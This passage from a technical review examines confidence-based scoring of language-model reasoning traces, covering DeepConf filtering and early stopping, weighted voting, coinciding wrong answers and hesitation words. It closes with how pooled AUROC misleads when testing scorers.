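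Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to cases where the model is most confident in a wrong answer. They scored traces by their lowest window and compared each rule at its best number of traces, up to 512, for five models and four contests. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and lowered it in the other eight, by up to 4.7. The average gain was 1.2 points. Keeping the top 90% never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points, but the average gain was only 0.2. Fu and colleagues recommend keeping the top 90% when stability matters most, though a majority vote would work nearly as well.

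Less extreme filters still carry the risk. Keeping half of the traces instead of all of them raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy on HMMT from 69.6% to 73.4%, and keeping a tenth raised it to 79.0%. The same filters lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME25 from 82.6% to 79.5% and 77.9%. Without known answers, a user can't tell whether filtering is helping or hurting.

### Stopping weak traces early

Filtering finished traces wastes most of the computation, because the model writes 512 traces and the vote uses 51. DeepConf's second algorithm scores a trace by its lowest window while the model is writing it. For each question, it works as follows:

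1. The model writes 16 warm-up traces in full, and the program finds each trace's lowest mean confidence over any window of 2,048 tokens.
2. The program sets a stopping threshold that only the best warm-up traces meet. The version called DeepConf-low sets it so that the top 10% pass, and DeepConf-high so that the top 90% pass.
3. The program takes a weighted vote and divides the leading answer's weight by the total weight. If the result is at least 0.95, it returns that answer.
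4. Otherwise, the model starts another trace. After each token, the program updates the mean confidence of the latest window, and it abandons the trace if this falls below the threshold.
5. If the trace reaches its end, its vote joins the others. The program goes back to step 3 until it reaches consensus or uses up its budget of, for example, 512 traces.

A trace's lowest window score can only fall or stay the same as the trace continues, so a trace that drops below the threshold will stay below it. Stopping it early therefore has the same effect on the vote as filtering it out later. This would not be true of a whole-trace mean, which can rise again.

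However, the threshold is only an estimate. The top 10% of 16 traces is one or two traces, so one warm-up trace with an unusually high score can set a threshold that few later traces meet. On HMMT, DeepSeek-8B reached 76.8% accuracy with 8 warm-up traces, 77.6% with 16 and 78.2% with 32, compared with 79.0% when the program filtered 512 finished traces.

The largest reduction in tokens was on AIME25 with GPT-OSS-120B. Majority voting used 323 million tokens, while DeepConf-low used 49 million (84.7% fewer) and raised accuracy from 97.1% to 97.9%. With Qwen3-8B on the same contest, DeepConf-low used 52.7% fewer tokens but lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 78.1%.

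Much of the saving comes from stopping at a consensus, not from cutting off weak traces. Fu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-32B on AIME24 allow a rough split between the two:

| Method | Tokens, with weak traces cut off | Tokens, also stopping at consensus |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf-high | 194 million | 88 million |
| DeepConf-low | 140 million | 66 million |

A majority vote over 512 full traces took 200 million tokens. Cutting off weak traces therefore saved 3% with DeepConf-high and 30% with DeepConf-low. The rest of the saving came from the 95% rule, which would also work with a plain majority vote. The majority vote in these comparisons did not use that rule and always generated all 512 traces, so only part of the headline savings came from using confidence.

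The 95% threshold also comes with no guarantee. A program that checks the vote after every trace has many chances to stop on a lucky run of agreement. *CITE* (2026) offers a stopping rule that limits the probability of this error, however often the program checks, and extends it to weighted votes. With unequal weights, the program has to test the leading answer against every rival, not just the runner-up. The analysis suggests that weighting allows an earlier stop when it widens the gap between the leader and its rivals without taking too much weight from the leader. The guarantee only covers which answer would win with unlimited samples, so if the model usually takes the shortcut, the rule will choose 50 km/h even though it is wrong.

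### 280 comparisons with a majority vote

A test on a wider range of questions found almost no benefit from weighting. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) collected eight traces per question from eight model configurations. The configurations were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with its reasoning mode on and off, two Olmo-3 reasoning models, and two Gemma-3 models without a reasoning mode. The 1,171 questions came from the benchmarks MATH-500, AIME, AMC (another American mathematics contest), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

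Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the vote. Six used one signal each: a probe, token entropy, log-probability, trace length, agreement among the samples, or hedging words such as "maybe". The seventh was a selector trained on all six. Testing each method in eight configurations on five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons with a majority vote. None showed a significant gain after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

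The p-values are not very informative by themselves, because the two votes rarely differed. They agreed in 98.5% of 65,576 decisions, which left most of the tests with too few disagreements to detect an effect. In the remaining 1,010 decisions, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the majority vote was right in the other 43.7%, weighting gained about 128 decisions, or 0.2 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with a small real benefit, but not with one large enough to matter to most users.

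The choice of signals may have contributed to this. Weighting by agreement can't overturn a majority, since it favours the answer that is already ahead. Length and hedging come from the text, not from the model's internal signals. None of the methods used DeepConf's token confidence or a score trained on the whole confidence trajectory.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

A majority vote relies on wrong answers being scattered. If four of ten traces answer 48 km/h and the other six give six different answers, 48 wins easily. If all six answer 50, it loses. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong traces for a question give the same answer:

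C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong traces, nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a, and the sum is over all distinct wrong answers. If six wrong traces all answer 50, the index is 1. If three answer 50 and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the index is 6/30, or 0.2.

Switching Qwen3's reasoning mode on or off leaves the weights unchanged, so a comparison between the modes isolates the effect of writing out the reasoning. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten cases:

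| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 522 distinct answers with reasoning off and 339 with it on. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model used every available option in both modes, but its wrong answers were less evenly spread with reasoning on.

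Part of the difference could arise because the model makes fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and those that remain are on harder questions, which might have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine cases with enough questions, by a median of 0.12. Only four of the nine increases were clearly distinguishable from zero on their own, so the evidence is mainly that all nine went in the same direction.

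The ratio n₁/n₂ in the rule for weighted votes rises when wrong traces agree on an answer. Four correct traces may beat six wrong ones without weighting by score if the wrong ones give different answers, but if all six agree, the correct traces need a mean score more than 1.5 times that of the wrong ones.

Reasoning models keep some of the benefit of voting, because they are also usually wrong on fewer questions. Averaged over the ten cases, the share of questions with at most three correct traces out of eight fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. When some but fewer than half of the traces were correct, a majority vote found the right answer for 9.8% of questions with the four reasoning configurations and 14.4% with the others. Althoubi predicted a difference in this direction, but it is not statistically significant. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors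 that a single sample would make, with or without reasoning.

### Why DeepConf gained and Althoubi's weighted votes did not

Althoubi's results on weighting agree with those of Fu and colleagues, but Althoubi explicitly left filtering out of the test, and DeepConf's gains come almost entirely from filtering. Averaged over all of Fu and colleagues' models and datasets, weighting every trace by its tail mean added only 0.2 points to a majority vote, while keeping only the top 10% of traces before weighting added 1.5. Weighting by the whole-trace mean or the lowest window left the average unchanged.

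They also differ in the number of traces. With eight candidates, a filter that keeps 10% leaves at most one, so filtering becomes best-of-N selection. Other tests of DeepConf with fewer candidates found little benefit. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks for agents that use websites, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) reports 43.8% for the best version of DeepConf with ten candidates and 43.2% for a majority vote. With 128 candidates, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* found that DeepConf's scores barely changed the vote unless the filter kept only 10%, and a filter that strict could lower accuracy. The paper suggests that such a filter needs a larger pool, since it keeps about 13 traces out of 128 but 51 out of 512. But Chronos did well with only 12 traces out of 128, so the quality of the score must matter too.

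Weighting can have a larger effect if the scores are far enough apart. The formula in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, which adds a multiple of the gain in confidence to the mean, beat a majority vote by 5.4% on average without discarding any traces. It also beat DeepConf's filtered tail mean by 1.7%. The multiplier probably explains much of the improvement. Suppose two traces both have a mean confidence of 17, but confidence rises by 1 along one and falls by 0.5 along the other. With a multiplier of 10, their scores are 27 and 12, a ratio of 2.25. If correct and wrong traces differed that much on average, a weighted vote could choose the correct answer even when wrong traces outnumbered correct ones two to one. It could also overturn a correct majority if confidence rose along the wrong traces instead.

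### When the most confident trace reasons worse

For some models, traces with higher scores tend to have worse reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* tests this on nine models and six benchmarks, with 50 questions for each model-benchmark pair. For each question, it compares the most confident of 16 traces with one drawn at random from the other 15. GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct answer, rated both traces for faithfulness, coherence, usefulness of the steps and factual accuracy. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

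| Model | Random trace | Most confident trace | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.623 | 0.699 | +0.076 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.792 | 0.842 | +0.050 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.700 | 0.735 | +0.035 |
| Phi-4 | 0.765 | 0.787 | +0.022 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.616 | 0.583 | −0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.744 | 0.709 | −0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.732 | 0.640 | −0.092 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.418 | 0.294 | −0.123 |
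| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.740 | 0.606 | −0.134 |

The most confident trace was better for four models and worse for five. Phi-4-Reasoning's large drop comes from repetition, which raises a trace's confidence but lowers its rating. In one of its most confident traces, the model correctly divides 249 pages by 3 days to get 83 pages a day, then repeats its final answer for about 8,600 characters.

This kind of repetition does little harm in a vote, which uses only the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident tenth of traces was more accurate than a single sample (79.3% versus 74.9%). But the most confident tenth was less accurate than a single sample for Gemma-7B (15.1% versus 27.9%) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B (49.8% versus 58.1%). These accuracies were calculated by pooling traces from different questions, so they may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

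## Why coherent but wrong traces score high

A confidence score measures how predictable a model's text is to the model itself, not whether the text is true. Even so, the scorers in earlier sections usually did better than chance at ranking correct traces above wrong ones. Knowing why predictability is related to correctness, and when it isn't, helps explain why some wrong traces still score high.

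### When growing certainty tracks the truth

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when a model that becomes surer of its answer also moves closer to the correct one. They cut a trace after step k and consider the probabilities that the model then gives to each possible final answer. Two quantities describe what the step did:

δₖ = answer entropy before step k − answer entropy after it

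Δₖ = log (probability of the correct answer after step k / its probability before)

If δₖ is positive, the model has become surer of some answer. If Δₖ is positive, the correct answer has become more likely. Neither fixes the sign of the other, so the paper states the connection as an assumption:

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] ≥ εₖ > 0

The assumption is that, among steps that reduce the model's uncertainty, the log-probability of the correct answer rises on average. The average is over many questions and traces, so the log-probability can still fall at a single step. The assumption doesn't apply to steps that increase the model's uncertainty or leave it unchanged.

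An example from the paper shows that the assumption can fail. A model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. Its next step changes the correct answer's probability to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 in both cases, so the model becomes more certain either way. But the average Δₖ is ½ log(0.9/0.5) + ½ log(0.1/0.5) = −0.51.

The negative sign comes from the logarithm, since the correct answer's average probability stays at 0.5. This average stays constant in any model, because the model's current probability for an answer is the average of its probabilities after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the step is. A step that the model samples from its own distribution therefore can't raise the correct answer's probability on average. The assumption can hold only because it leaves out the steps that increase entropy, on which the correct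 answer must lose probability on average if it gains on the rest.

Whether a fall in entropy is a good sign depends largely on which answer the model already favours. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one has a probability of 0.8. The next step moves it to 0.9 three times in four and to 0.5 otherwise. Entropy falls in the first case and rises in the second, so every fall is a good sign. Now suppose the wrong answer has the 0.8 instead. The entropies are the same, so any score based on entropy alone is the same in both situations, even though each fall now lowers the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.1.

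So when there are only two possible answers, the assumption is nearly the same as assuming that the model usually leans towards the correct one already. This fits Kong and colleagues' observation that early confidence is a good sign on problems that a model usually solves and a bad sign on hard ones.

### Following the 50 km/h trace

The car problem shows what happens when the model is more likely to use the wrong method. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the model starts by averaging the two speeds 60% of the time and by working out the travel times the other 40%.

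| Point in the trace | Probability of 48 | Probability of 50 | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing an approach | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After "average the two speeds" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| After "find the total travel time" | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Both openings make the model much surer. The shortcut leaves it slightly surer than the valid approach does, and gives a Δₖ of −3.0.

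After that, each token's probability depends on everything already written, including the false premise. In the table below, each phrase counts as a single token, and the probabilities are again invented.

| Shortcut trace | Probability | Travel-time trace | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two speeds | 0.60 | Find the total travel time | 0.40 |
| 60 + 40 = 100 | 0.97 | 120/60 = 2 hours | 0.97 |
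| 100/2 | 0.98 | 120/40 = 3 hours | 0.96 |
| = 50 | 0.99 | 240/5 = 48 | 0.97 |
| The answer is 50 km/h | 0.99 | The answer is 48 km/h | 0.98 |

The mean log-probability is −0.12 for the shortcut and −0.21 for the valid trace, so the wrong trace ranks first. The score measures how well each step fits the text before it. If someone has decided to add 60 and 40 and halve the total, the next number is 50, so the high probabilities after the opening line are correct.

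The false premise can show up in the signals only when the model adopts it. In a long trace, a brief dip in confidence there would hardly change the mean, and a scorer that uses only the tail, like Chronos, might miss it. Looking for the least confident point doesn't help here either, because the lowest probability in the table belongs to the valid trace, which has the less common opening.

In Kang and colleagues' quadratic example, by contrast, self-certainty stayed low for the rest of the solution after an early mistake. Perhaps that mistake led to awkward expressions that are rare in the model's training data. A familiar shortcut leads to familiar text, so self-certainty doesn't stay low after it.

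### How training affects the link

Ordinary next-token training teaches a model to imitate its training data. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning in that data carries information about the answers that follow it, a model that imitates the data closely enough will write reasoning that carries information about its own answers. The theorem doesn't require those answers to be correct. The researchers expect the link with correctness to come from later training, when developers fine-tune the model on correct solutions or reward it for correct answers.

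To test this, they ran sixteen models on four benchmarks. They cut each trace at regular points, sampled 16 continuations from each point to estimate the answer probabilities, and calculated the correlation along the trace between answer entropy and −log P(correct answer). The coefficient is positive if the model became surer as the correct answer became more likely, and negative if it became surer as that answer became less likely.

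| Model | GSM8K, base model | GSM8K, instruction-tuned | MATH, base model | MATH, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Instruction tuning raised the coefficient in every row, on both benchmarks. In a more controlled experiment, fine-tuning the base Gemma-2-2B model on worked GSM8K solutions raised the coefficient from negative to positive. The base Qwen models already had high coefficients on GSM8K, perhaps because their pretraining data included many worked solutions.

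The researchers say that these experiments do not test the assumption itself, because that would require estimating the average gain at every step. The coefficient also overlaps with accuracy, since it tends to be positive when a trace settles on the correct answer and negative when it settles on a wrong one. A model that becomes more accurate should therefore score higher on average, whatever else has changed.

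The most surprising result is for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its much larger model, R1. Its coefficient was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on MATH, the lowest of all sixteen models there, although it was the only one trained to write long reasoning traces. The paper attributes low values on MATH to problems that exceeded the models' abilities, but generation also stopped after 600 tokens, and reasoning models often need thousands. A continuation cut off at that limit has no answer, and the study counts "no answer" as one of the possible answers. The model's continuations may simply have become more and more certain to be cut off.

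### Mistakes that repeat in every sample

If a model assigns a high enough probability to a wrong answer, drawing more samples will not expose the mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided errors into those a model repeats across samples and those that vary, then measured how well existing methods detect each kind.

Semantic entropy, one of these methods, groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates how evenly they spread over the groups. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, it detected varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

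The definition of semantic entropy explains most of this drop. When every sample gives the same answer, semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, so a correct answer can at best tie with a repeated wrong one. Tan and colleagues found that token probabilities and probes on hidden states also did worse on repeated errors, although neither has this built-in limit. The study used short factual answers, and the drop may be smaller for long traces, which give a scorer more information.

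Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked for repeated errors on harder questions. Fifty-three students on a graduate computer science course each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Only two or three students tried each question on average, but they wrote their own prompts, so a quirk of one prompt can't explain these errors.

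Models from different companies also made some of the same errors. On 46 of the questions, GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong 14 times, and they chose the same wrong option in 10 of these. Ding calculates that each model's general preference for certain letters would produce about five matches. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

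Some of this agreement is about an option's position rather than its content. Ding reran 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of where the correct answer was. A few answer keys may also be wrong. On one question, the listed answer was B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models chose D.

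These figures measure agreement, not token confidence, and the GPT-4.1 models are not reasoning models.

### Scoring traces with the steps masked or shuffled

A stronger claim is that confidence scores barely register whether one step follows from another. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested it by disrupting the scoring. They sampled ten traces per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini on five benchmarks. They then selected one trace by self-certainty, mean log-probability or entropy, and repeated the selection after each of these changes:

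- Masking hid all the earlier steps while the model scored a step. A harsher version also hid the question.
- A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, calculated the scores in place of the model that wrote the traces.
- Shuffling put the sentences of each trace in random order before scoring.
- Paraphrasing reworded each sentence separately, and truncation removed the end of the trace.

The candidates and their answers stayed the same, so accuracy could change only if the score picked a different trace. Kim and Kim report an average loss of less than one percentage point and conclude that the scores mainly reflect fluent sentences. In the car problem, "60 + 40 = 100" would then score well by itself, whether or not adding the speeds made sense.

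However, stable accuracy means little unless we know how often a random choice would be right. On MATH-500, the selected Qwen trace was right 95.6% of the time before masking and 95.4% after. If about 95% of the candidates were right, no change to the scoring could do much damage. The relevant measure is the gain over random choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random choice is right 55% of the time, a choice by the original score 60% and a choice by the disrupted score 56%. Accuracy falls by only four points, but the gain over random choice falls by four-fifths, from five points to one.

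Kim and Kim give a figure for random choice in only one case, 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. In their main table, selection using the undisturbed scores reached 21.7% in that case, and selection using the masked scores reached 24.2%. The undisturbed scores were already no better than chance, so masking had no advantage to remove.

The paraphrasing and truncation tests used only Qwen's traces on MATH-500, where there was hardly any room for a loss. The truncation result is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives the cut-off in characters in one place and in tokens in another. The average trace was about 22,000 characters, or very roughly 5,500 tokens, so if the paper's "short" prefixes of 5,000 to 10,000 are in tokens, they contain most or all of an average trace.

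More seriously, the paper's text, main tables and appendix are inconsistent. The table below gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the five benchmarks. The appendix lists the three scores separately, so its column shows their average.

| Disruption | Model | Text | Main tables | Appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller scoring model | Qwen | 0.7, direction not given | −5.1 | −2.4 |
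| Smaller scoring model | Llama | +0.3 | −3.7 | −1.5 |
| Smaller scoring model | Phi | −0.3 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | Qwen | −0.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Shuffled sentences | Llama | 0.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Shuffled sentences | Phi | +1.1 | +2.2 | −1.3 |

The reported results conflict most for Qwen on GPQA-Diamond with the smaller scoring model. The drop in accuracy is 19.2 points in the main table (from 52.0% to 32.8%), 3.9 points in the text, and 1.2 points on average in the appendix. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K is also 36% in the main tables but 96% in the appendix, which is far more plausible for grade-school problems.

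The appendix supports a weaker claim, that disrupting the steps usually changes accuracy by a few points at most. This does not show that the scores do not depend on the logic, because Kim and Kim disrupted all ten candidates in the same way, and every score could have dropped sharply without changing the order. A more informative test would change one premise in one trace and check whether that trace falls in the ranking.

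Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also tried shuffling but got a very different result. On 100 GSM8K problems and four models, scrambling the tokens of each partial trace reduced their coefficient from between 0.52 and 0.80 to between −0.13 and 0.02. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Scrambling tokens destroys the sentences as well as their order, and the models then had to continue from the scrambled text to an answer. Kim and Kim kept every sentence intact and only recalculated its score. A model clearly needs readable reasoning to reach an answer, but that doesn't show whether its confidence depends on the reasoning being valid.

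Kim and Kim propose subtracting half of the masked score from the ordinary one, so that the remainder reflects the connections between steps. They report a gain of 0.39 points in the text, but in their table, ordinary self-certainty does better by 0.05 to 1.34 points on all five benchmarks when the traces are undisturbed.

### Does reasoning raise confidence in wrong answers?

Writing out more reasoning could make a model more confident in a mistake, since each new sentence adds context that supports the answer. Althoubi's comparison in the previous section suggests this, because Qwen3's wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was switched on. Direct measurements of confidence give less clear evidence.

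Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, report that reasoning models are systematically overconfident on factual multiple-choice questions. Confidence in the final answer averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of only 4.4 points, and predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.57. Li et al. attribute the overconfidence to the long reasoning before the answer, but they did not measure the same model's confidence with and without that reasoning.

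The study's formula also inflates its confidence figures. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, "The", "correct", "answer", ":" and the option letter. A model told to end with this sentence should give the first four probabilities close to 1. If they are exactly 1 and the letter's probability is 0.70, the formula gives 0.70^(1/5), or 93%. The lowest confidence in the study, 75%, would then correspond to a letter probability of 0.24, about the same as guessing among four options. But the formula doesn't explain the poor AUROC, because taking a fifth root doesn't change the order of the answers.

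In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after training on long reasoning traces. They measured token confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and had a language model rate how decisive the wording sounded.

| Model | Benchmark | Token confidence, before → after | Decisive wording, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
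| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.79 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SuperGPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 0.96 → 0.87 | 0.97 → 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SuperGPQA | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.96 → 0.58 |

Both models sounded more hesitant after the training, but token confidence rose in Llama and fell in Qwen. The comparison doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show whether confidence rose specifically for wrong answers.

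A more direct test in Ding's data goes against the idea. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 mini reached at least 80% agreement in 59% of cases, both with and without instructions to reason step by step. Reasoning lowered the share of wrong answers among these cases from 39% to 28%, so it made high agreement more trustworthy, at least in a model without special training for reasoning.

There is better evidence that confidence can be high where accuracy is low. Gani and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-8B got only 6% right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with an average token confidence of 0.73. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, it got 76% right with a lower confidence of 0.67. The kind of text may explain this, since *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* found that models have higher confidence on digits and symbols than on words, and legal arguments contain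 few formulas. QwQ-32B did not show the same mismatch. Its confidence was 0.61 on the exam and 0.74 on LegalBench, in line with its accuracy.

### Correct traces that hesitate

A correct trace can also score low. Suppose a model averages the speeds to get 50 km/h, then writes "Wait, the car spends longer on the slow leg" and corrects its answer to 48. With invented confidences for four equal windows, a trace that stops at 50 km/h might have 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the corrected trace 6, 6, 2 and 5, where the 2 is the window in which the model notices its mistake. The wrong trace then scores higher by mean (6 against 4.75), by lowest window (6 against 2) and by last window (6 against 5).

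Real traces seem to behave somewhat like this. Fu and colleagues saw confidence drop around words such as "wait", and Gani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between a trace's token confidence and how decisive the trace sounds.

In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability of such words at the start of a new paragraph in three models of 32 billion parameters. In the DeepSeek-R1 model, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in wrong traces and 15.4% in correct ones. "Therefore" was less likely in wrong traces (1.6%) than in correct ones (4.1%).

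A scorer could use this difference, but "wait" is far from proof of an error. The model got about 81% of the questions right, so if correct and wrong traces had the same number of paragraphs on average, around 72% of the paragraphs that open with "Wait" would be in correct traces. The comparison also pools traces from different questions, so part of the difference may arise because models hesitate more on hard questions.

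Hwang and colleagues then cut traces short at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer at each one. In traces that ended correctly, the probability usually jumped at one point instead of rising gradually. Many instances of "wait" came just before the jump, while the model was reconsidering its approach. Others came after, while the model was checking an answer it had already reached.

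How often a "wait" is followed by a large rise in the correct answer's probability depends on the model's training. The DeepSeek-R1 model learned from about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many instances of "wait" as the DeepSeek-R1 model, but each was about a quarter as likely to be followed by such a rise. It seems to have learned to write "wait" more readily than to use it well.

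Preventing the models from writing words associated with wrong answers, such as "wait" and "alternatively", had similar results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the DeepSeek-R1 model and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B, but rose from 70.2% to 71.2% for s1.1-32B. In the first two models, which had more training, these words appear more often in wrong traces but also help produce right answers.

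Penalising hesitation can still improve the accuracy of a vote. Hwang and colleagues scored 32 traces per problem by the probability of words associated with correct answers minus that of words associated with wrong ones, and discarded the lowest 20% before the vote. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 63.3% with a majority vote to 70.0% for QwQ-32B and from 53.3% to 56.7% for s1.1-32B, and stayed at 60.0% for the DeepSeek-R1 model. The test has 30 problems, so QwQ-32B gained two problems and s1.1-32B gained one.

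## Testing a scorer before relying on it

Some coherent but wrong traces score high, and some correct traces score low because they hesitate. How often this happens depends on the model and the questions, so anyone who plans to use a scorer needs to test it on traces with known answers, ideally from the same model and the same kind of question. A sensible order is:

1. Split the data by question, so that all traces of a question are in the same part. Use one part for training, one for choosing settings such as the filter strength, and one only for the final test.
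2. Measure the ranking within each question. This takes several traces per question, some right and some wrong.
3. Compare the scorer with simple baselines, such as trace length and agreement among the candidates.
4. Repeat the test on a new kind of task, and on every model that the scorer will serve.
5. Apply the complete decision rule to as many candidates as it will receive in practice. Count the questions it gets right that a majority vote gets wrong, and the reverse.

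Writing down expectations before the test also helps. Althoubi, whose study found no reliable gain from weighted votes, recorded 16 numerical predictions before running the analyses, and five did not hold. Althoubi also decided in advance whether a high or low value of each signal would count as good. Reversing a signal turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28, so a tester who picks the direction after seeing the results can make noise look slightly informative.

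### Why pooled AUROC misleads

Suppose a model writes ten traces for an easy question and ten for a hard one. Nine of the easy question's traces are right, and the scorer gives all ten 0.9. Only one of the hard question's traces is right, and the scorer gives all ten 0.3. Pooling the traces gives 10 right and 10 wrong ones, which form 100 pairs:

| Right trace from | Wrong trace from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
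|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Right trace scores higher | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong trace scores higher | 0 |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within each question it is 0.5, and the scorer is no help in choosing between candidates.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* writes the pooled figure as a weighted average:

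pooled AUROC = (N_same × A_same + N_diff × A_diff) / (N_same + N_diff)

N_same is the number of pairs from the same question, and A_same is the AUROC over those pairs. N_diff and A_diff are the same quantities for pairs from different questions. When there are many questions, nearly all pairs come from different ones, so A_same hardly affects the overall AUROC. A_diff was higher than A_same in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and signal in the paper.

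A predictor can have a high pooled AUROC without using the trace at all. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) built such a predictor for software agents from task difficulty alone. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945, but its AUROC within a task was exactly 0.5. Predictors that used the agent's run had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within a task.

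Pooling can also make a good scorer look bad. Suppose another scorer gives the easy question's right traces 0.5 and its wrong one 0.4, and gives the hard question's right trace 0.8 and its wrong ones 0.7. It picks a right trace for both questions, but it scores the wrong trace higher in the 81 pairs in the first row of the table, so its pooled AUROC is 0.19. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of a similar reversal when testers pool datasets of different difficulty, and compares it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses in the combined data.

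If a dataset has only one trace per question, a tester can't compare right and wrong traces for the same question. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), the best remaining test is whether adding the scorer improves a predictor that uses only the question. With several traces per question, a tester might estimate difficulty from the accuracy of the *other* traces. But if four of ten traces are right, each right trace has three right ones among the other nine, and each wrong trace has four. Every wrong trace therefore gets a higher estimated accuracy than every right one, and the estimate's within-question AUROC is always 0.

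The within-question average can be taken over questions, which weights them equally, or over pairs of one right and one wrong trace. Averaging over pairs gives more weight to evenly divided questions, because a question with five right and five wrong traces supplies 25 pairs, while one with nine right and one wrong supplies nine. Questions whose traces are all right or all wrong drop out either way, so a report should include how many questions remain.

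### Trace length as a rival explanation

Wrong traces tend to be longer than right ones. *U-Space* (2026) pooled the traces of three models, and the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. Many signals change with length, so a scorer may do little more than measure length indirectly.

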